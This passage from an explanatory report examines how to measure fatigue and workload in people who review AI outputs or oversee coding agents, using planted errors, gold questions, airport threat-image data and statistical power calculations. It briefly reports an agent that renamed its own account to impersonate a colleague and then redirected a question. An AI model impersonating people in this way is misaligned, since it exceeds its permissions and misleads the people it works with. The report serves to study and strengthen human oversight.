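Turan says he assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people. The curve surely overestimates how well fresh reviewers perform. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 39% of silent faults, and Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early. The curve may also exaggerate fatigue in some jobs. It predicts that the mammography readers would have missed 80% of cancers from their 65th case on, but the share of cancers they detected did not fall significantly over 200 cases.

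The model also leaves out recovery. If a break after every 25 reviews fully restored the reviewer's attention, she would catch every fault in all 100 actions, and a filter would only save her time.

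## How could overseer load be measured in practice?

An employer can test how workload affects a reviewer's judgment by planting known errors in the work she normally reviews and counting how many she catches as her workload changes. The employer also has to record what the work demanded, how hard it felt to her and what she did, because a missed error doesn't show why she missed it. Workload measures often give different results, so they should be reported separately instead of combined into one load score.

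### One protocol for raters and one for overseers

| What to record | Rating answers | Overseeing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task demand | Pairs per hour, words per pair, difficulty, time limit | Requests per hour, size of each change, difficulty, agents running, interruptions |
| Effort | One nine-point question after five random pairs each afternoon | The same question at three random moments each day, about the last ten minutes |
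| Behaviour | Time compared with her usual time, whether she reached the end of both answers, sources opened | Time compared with his usual time, files opened, tests run |
| Accuracy | Pairs with a planted error, and pairs known to be sound | Harmless copies of dangerous commands, finished work with a planted fault, and known good items |

The middle column would suit the medical rater, and the right-hand column would suit the programmer. In both jobs, someone else has to judge how difficult an item is, such as an expert who looks at a sample beforehand. If the employer judged difficulty by how long the rater took, he couldn't tell whether the item was hard or the rater was slow for some other reason.

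The effort question should appear immediately after she submits a choice and before she learns whether it was right, because learning that she made an error would affect her answer. Asking at random times keeps her from preparing for the question. Answering it five times takes less than a minute in total, and she can fill in the full NASA-TLX at the end of the day.

Review time is informative only when compared with the person's own usual time. Suppose a rater usually takes 200 seconds to review a pair of responses totalling 800 words, which is a normal reading speed. If she takes 120 seconds, she has either skipped something or recognised the problem at once. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. Practice could also make reviews shorter, so these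 signs need to be checked by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

When a programmer oversees a coding agent, counting the tests they run and the files they open is too crude, since much of the checking in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed the planted fault. The log should record whether the programmer opened the file or ran the test that would expose it.

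Planted faults should also resemble the errors agents make. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The typical error entered 18% of the way through, and in 72% of runs the record contained evidence against it before the run failed. In one example, an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A realistic test might therefore plant a false assumption early in a log and put the evidence against it further down.

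Employers must make sure that planted errors do no harm. They should leave planted pairs out of the training data and give the reviewer the clean version of a code change afterwards. Approving a planted command should do nothing, as in Anthropic's test of 1,053 people.

The detection response task is worth the extra effort in short trials, to compare two review screens or to find out whether a simpler measure, such as relative time, follows load at all. Eye tracking is most useful for explaining misses. If most raters who missed a wrong dosage never looked at the line containing it, a better layout might help. If they read the line and moved on, they may need more training or more time. Eye tracking adds little for a one-line permission prompt.

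### Gold questions in labelling work

Companies that buy labels already plant items with known answers, called gold questions, among the ordinary ones. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, say that each gold question should have one clear answer and look like the ordinary items, that the right answers should cover the options evenly, and that no worker should see the same question often. But the set has to be small, because experts must write the answers and the company pays workers for labels it already has. The same questions therefore keep coming up, and workers who tell each other which questions they've seen can work out which ones are gold.

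When Checco and colleagues told workers which questions were probably gold, the workers spent more time on those but did not neglect the others. Recognizing gold questions therefore doesn't necessarily lead to bad work, but it makes the measurement unreliable, because accuracy on questions that get extra time is a poor guide to accuracy on the rest.

Preferences are harder to check because two careful raters can disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend testing raters with pairs of responses that have a nearly certain answer and the same format as ordinary pairs. In their experiments, such pairs revealed raters' behaviour better than traditional attention checks. However, these pairs are often easy, so a rater who skims may still get them right. To detect the effects of load, the employer needs pairs whose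 correct answer is known but not obvious to the rater. The employer could, for example, ask a pharmacist to take a good response and multiply one dosage by ten.

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues describe two rules from earlier research for how many gold questions to use. One is to use one gold question for every four questions. The other is to use the square root of the number of labels a person gives, which is about 8 for an afternoon of 60 pairs and about 89 for 7,900 pairs.

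They also asked online workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose, and they suggest high cognitive load as one possible reason. They tried five remedies, including higher pay for photographs with more faces and splitting the task into parts. Quality improved only when workers received feedback on their answers to gold questions, and the best version of this raised accuracy by 7.5%. Feedback therefore changes the behaviour an employer is trying to measure, so the employer can use it to train people but should withhold it while comparing workloads.

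### Threat Image Projection at airports

Airports have the most experience with planted errors. Threat Image Projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image.

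Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They set the threshold at a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. Scores reached that threshold with 93 planted images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

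The number doubled because the average catch rate rose to around 90%, which left less room for differences between people. Screeners may have become more skilled or simply learned to recognize the pictures. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, but every object appeared in four images, from different angles, so there were only about 500 different objects. The average screener saw 345 planted images every half-year, or about 690 a year. An employer with 50 planted dosage errors would face the same problem much sooner.

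Screeners with higher scores on planted images (TIP scores) were also more likely to catch people smuggling test items. In nearly 1,200 tests, people were hired to try to carry weapons or fake bombs through security, and screeners caught 79% of them. A TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of catching the smuggler, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But Buser and colleagues used TIP scores from the six months before and after each test, so the scores did not strictly predict the results. Screeners also caught a larger share of planted images than of smuggled items, so TIP scores are better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

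Some planted images look fake. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or sit at an odd angle while everything else lies flat in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 images with and without the planted threat. About one image in six had a visible flaw. Odd angles made threats easier to find, while impossible positions made no clear difference. They estimate that without the odd angles, screeners would miss 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%, so the measure remains usable despite the flaws.

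Planted errors in text and code could have similar flaws, such as a dosage in a different number format or a line of code in another programmer's style. Before using them, the employer could show a few people a mixture of planted and genuine errors and ask which were planted. If people guess much better than chance, the planted errors need more work.

A screener who presses the button and learns that no planted image is present may wrongly assume the bag is safe. Similarly, a programmer who gets used to seeing "well done, that was a test" might treat a real dangerous command as a test too. Airports also test screeners by sending people through security with real objects, which keeps screeners expecting threats. Buser and colleagues advise against replacing those tests with TIP.

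### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the medical rater's employer wants to know whether raters catch 80% of planted errors with four minutes per pair but only 60% with two and a half. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of planted errors he needs in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4\,]}{(0.8 - 0.6)^2} \approx 79$$

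If 1% of pairs contain a planted error, each condition needs 7,900 pairs to include 79 planted errors. One rater who does 60 pairs an afternoon would need 132 afternoons per condition. Twenty raters working at that rate would need about seven afternoons each, and each would see about four planted errors.

The formula assumes that each catch or miss is independent, but a rater who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. If a share ρ of the variation comes from differences between people, and each person meets *m* planted errors, the employer has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a field trial with baggage screeners, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) estimated that share at about 10%. With that share and separate groups of raters in the two conditions, the employer would need about 103 planted errors per condition if each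 rater met four, but 229 if each met twenty. It is therefore better to test many raters briefly than a few at length. It is better still to have every rater work under both conditions, because most of the differences between people then cancel out.

A higher seeding rate would save time, since at 10% the employer would need only 790 pairs per condition. But people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, raters who would catch 70% of errors at the 1% rate might catch 84% at the 10% rate. The employer can still compare two workloads if he uses the same rate for both, but he shouldn't assume that the catch rate, or even the effect of load, will be the same in ordinary work.

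The sensitivity measure can be misleading here as well. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), an experiment with simulated baggage screening, changing the share of bags with a threat shifted screeners' criterion. Its authors recommend a variant of d′ that allows impressions of bad items to vary more than impressions of good ones:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) - s\,\Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

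Here *s* is the spread of impressions of good items divided by the spread for bad ones, about 0.6 in baggage screening. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors with 10% false alarms when errors are common, and 69% with 3% false alarms when they are rare. Her d′ rises from 2.12 to 2.38, as if she had become more perceptive, but her *d*ₐ hardly changes, from 1.95 to 1.97, because she has mainly become less willing to flag items. The 0.6 figure may not apply to AI outputs, but an employer can estimate *s* by having reviewers rate how suspicious each item seems.

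All of this requires a false-alarm rate. Buser and colleagues could not calculate one because screeners also rejected bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles, and the system did not separate these rejections from mistakes. An employer can avoid this problem by including items known to be good.

### Does the load measure predict misses?

A load measure is useful to an employer if it predicts misses that could not be predicted from timing and task difficulty alone. The field trial with baggage screeners offers a partial template for testing this. Buser and colleagues modelled the chance of catching a planted image from time on task, images per minute, date and time of day, and accounted for differences between screeners and between sessions.

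Their measure of task load has a weakness, though. A screener who rushes examines more images per minute, so a high load could be a result of carelessness as well as a cause of misses. The remedy is to assign the demand at random. For each half-day, the employer's software could choose between a limit of four minutes per pair and one of two and a half, whatever the rater would have preferred. He would then fit a model such as

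$$\ln\frac{P(\text{miss})}{1-P(\text{miss})} = b_0 + b_1 L + b_2 D + b_3 h + u_i$$

*L* is the load reading, *D* is the difficulty of the planted error, *h* is the number of hours since the rater's last break, and *u*ᵢ is the rater's usual tendency to miss errors. The load reading has to come from just before the planted error, so that finding the error cannot affect it.

He should first check that the shorter limit raises *L* and the number of misses. If it does, *b*₁ shows whether the reading adds anything to the other information. He can then add the time limit to the model. If *b*₁ drops to nearly zero, he doesn't need the load measure, because the time limit already gives him as much information. If the reading still helps, he has to test the model on raters whose data he didn't use to build it.

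Testing whether load readings predict catches takes more data than comparing two conditions. Suppose raters catch 80% of planted errors, and a reading one standard deviation above average lowers the odds of a catch by 30%, which brings the catch rate down to about 74%. Detecting that effect with 80% power takes roughly 390 planted errors, or about 770 if difficulty, hours and the rater's identity already explain half of the variation in the readings. If 1% of pairs contain a planted error, 770 errors require 77,000 pairs, which would take twenty raters 64 working days. Only a large employer, or several small ones that pooled their data, could do this.

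Random assignment shows that shorter time limits cause misses. It does not prove that load is the reason, since annoyance at being hurried could also cause them. For setting limits, the reason matters less than whether the predictions hold.

### Overload, boredom or indifference?

A person can miss errors because she has too much to do, too little to do or no reason to care. Workload ratings may not separate these cases. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer in turn and found this ineffective and frustrating. A high workload score from such a task could reflect the time limit, the frustration or a sense that the work was pointless.

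An experiment can separate the causes if the employer also varies something that affects motivation but not demand, such as a bonus for each error caught. The invented catch rates below show the patterns to look for.

| Main cause of misses | Light load | Light load, bonus | Heavy load | Heavy load, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Boredom | 60% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
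| Low motivation | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |

If the bonus restores accuracy under a heavy load, the rater had capacity to spare. Boredom should also make her miss obvious errors, not just doubtful ones. Results will probably be mixed, and a third level of demand would help show whether accuracy peaks in the middle. The bonus also gives people a reason to flag everything, so the employer should deduct the same amount for each false alarm or compare *d*ₐ instead of catch rates.

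Researchers can also change motivation without money, for example by letting reviewers choose what to concentrate on. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. If accuracy improves when reviewers have this choice, with the same number of items and the same time limit, overload was probably not the main problem.

### Surveillance, targets and pay

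Mitchell and colleagues, who propose several of these load measures, call them a form of workplace surveillance and warn that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Body signals are the most intrusive, since a pulse recording may reveal an illness unrelated to the job. They may also count as health data, which EU law protects more strictly than ordinary work records.

The simplest safeguard is to use body signals only in short studies with volunteers, since their value in daily monitoring is doubtful anyway. The rest of the data is harder to protect because researchers must compare each person with themselves, so they can't make the records fully anonymous. Someone outside the reviewer's line of management could hold the individual records and report only team results. This reduces the risk but depends on the employer keeping its word.

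Mitchell and colleagues also raise Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people have a reason to influence it. If managers reward long reviews, reviewers can leave the window open without working. If high effort ratings lead to a break, people may report high effort. Planted errors are harder to cheat, because the easiest way to score well is usually to find errors. They stay useful only if the employer keeps making new ones and counts false alarms.

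Low-paid raters have the most to lose from load measurement. On platforms that pay per item, raters already earn less per hour on hard items, and they answer questions about effort for free unless the employer pays for that time. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention a popular labelling company that charged its clients $6.12 an hour per worker. Raters who depend on such work may not admit that they are exhausted.

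Some companies also block raters who get too many gold questions wrong. With only a few questions, this punishes bad luck. Suppose a rater who catches 80% of errors has to catch at least four out of five. Her chance of failing is

$$1 - 0.8^5 - 5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 26\%$$

Buser and colleagues advise that a score have a reliability of at least 0.8 before it has consequences for anyone. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 planted images per screener.

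If pay has to depend on the results, a bonus proportional to the score is probably better than an all-or-nothing one. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal arrangement in which the employer can see exactly how careful a rater is. Checking 400 items instead of 100 reduces the shortfall from that ideal to about a quarter of its size with a proportional bonus, and to a little under half with an all-or-nothing one. But they assume that raters choose how careful to be. A bonus can't restore the attention of someone who has been reading for seven hours, so the employer should fix the workload before adjusting the pay.

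### Shift length, queue size and escalation

Baggage screening is one of the few jobs in which researchers have used planted errors to test a legal time limit. EU rules require screeners to stop examining images after 20 minutes. An airport security expert told Buser and colleagues that the rule probably came from vigilance research, not from studies of baggage screening. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, performance did not fall over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks, though breaks made the work less distressing.

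Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions at an airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20, and analysed results from 22 and 19 screeners respectively. Those in the longer group could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. They caught 85.5% of planted threats, and the 20-minute group caught 85.7%. Because detection rates varied a lot between screeners, the true difference could be up to about four percentage points in either direction.

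Within the longer sessions, the catch rate fell over time only when screeners examined many images per minute. An earlier study of real screening found a similar pattern. At more than 5.4 images a minute, screeners caught 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Buser and colleagues suggest allowing 30 to 40 minutes, which most of their screeners also preferred. Because the decline depended on pace as well as time, a single limit on hours seems too blunt. An employer could allow long sessions on quiet days and shorter ones when the queue is full.

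Limits on pace may achieve less than he hopes. Only 15% of the images in the trial came at a high load. If screeners caught five percentage points fewer threats at those times, eliminating high load would raise the overall catch rate by less than one point. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in catches as time, load, date and time of day combined. Training people or matching them to the work might therefore help more, although an employer could use that result as an excuse to replace people instead of improving a bad job.

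Nobody seems to have tested comparable limits on people who oversee AI agents. A limit on the queue works only if the remaining agents wait or another person reviews their output. Suppose the programmer catches 80% of planted faults with three agents running and 60% with six. If he is limited to three and the other three carry on without review, he catches 80% of half the faults, or 40% of the total, compared with 60% when he reviewed all six.

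An escalation rule could use planted errors directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is weak evidence, however. Suppose a reviewer is overloaded a fifth of the time, and misses 40% of planted errors when she is and 20% when she isn't. After one miss, the probability that she is overloaded is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.2} = \frac{1}{3}$$

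After two misses in a row, the probability is one half if the misses are otherwise independent. That is high enough to justify offering the overseer a break or passing the next high-risk item to a colleague, but not sending her for retraining. If the whole team misses more errors whenever the queue grows, the problem lies in the job. It then calls for what Gaube and colleagues term systemic oversight, in which the people responsible redesign the task or the AI system.
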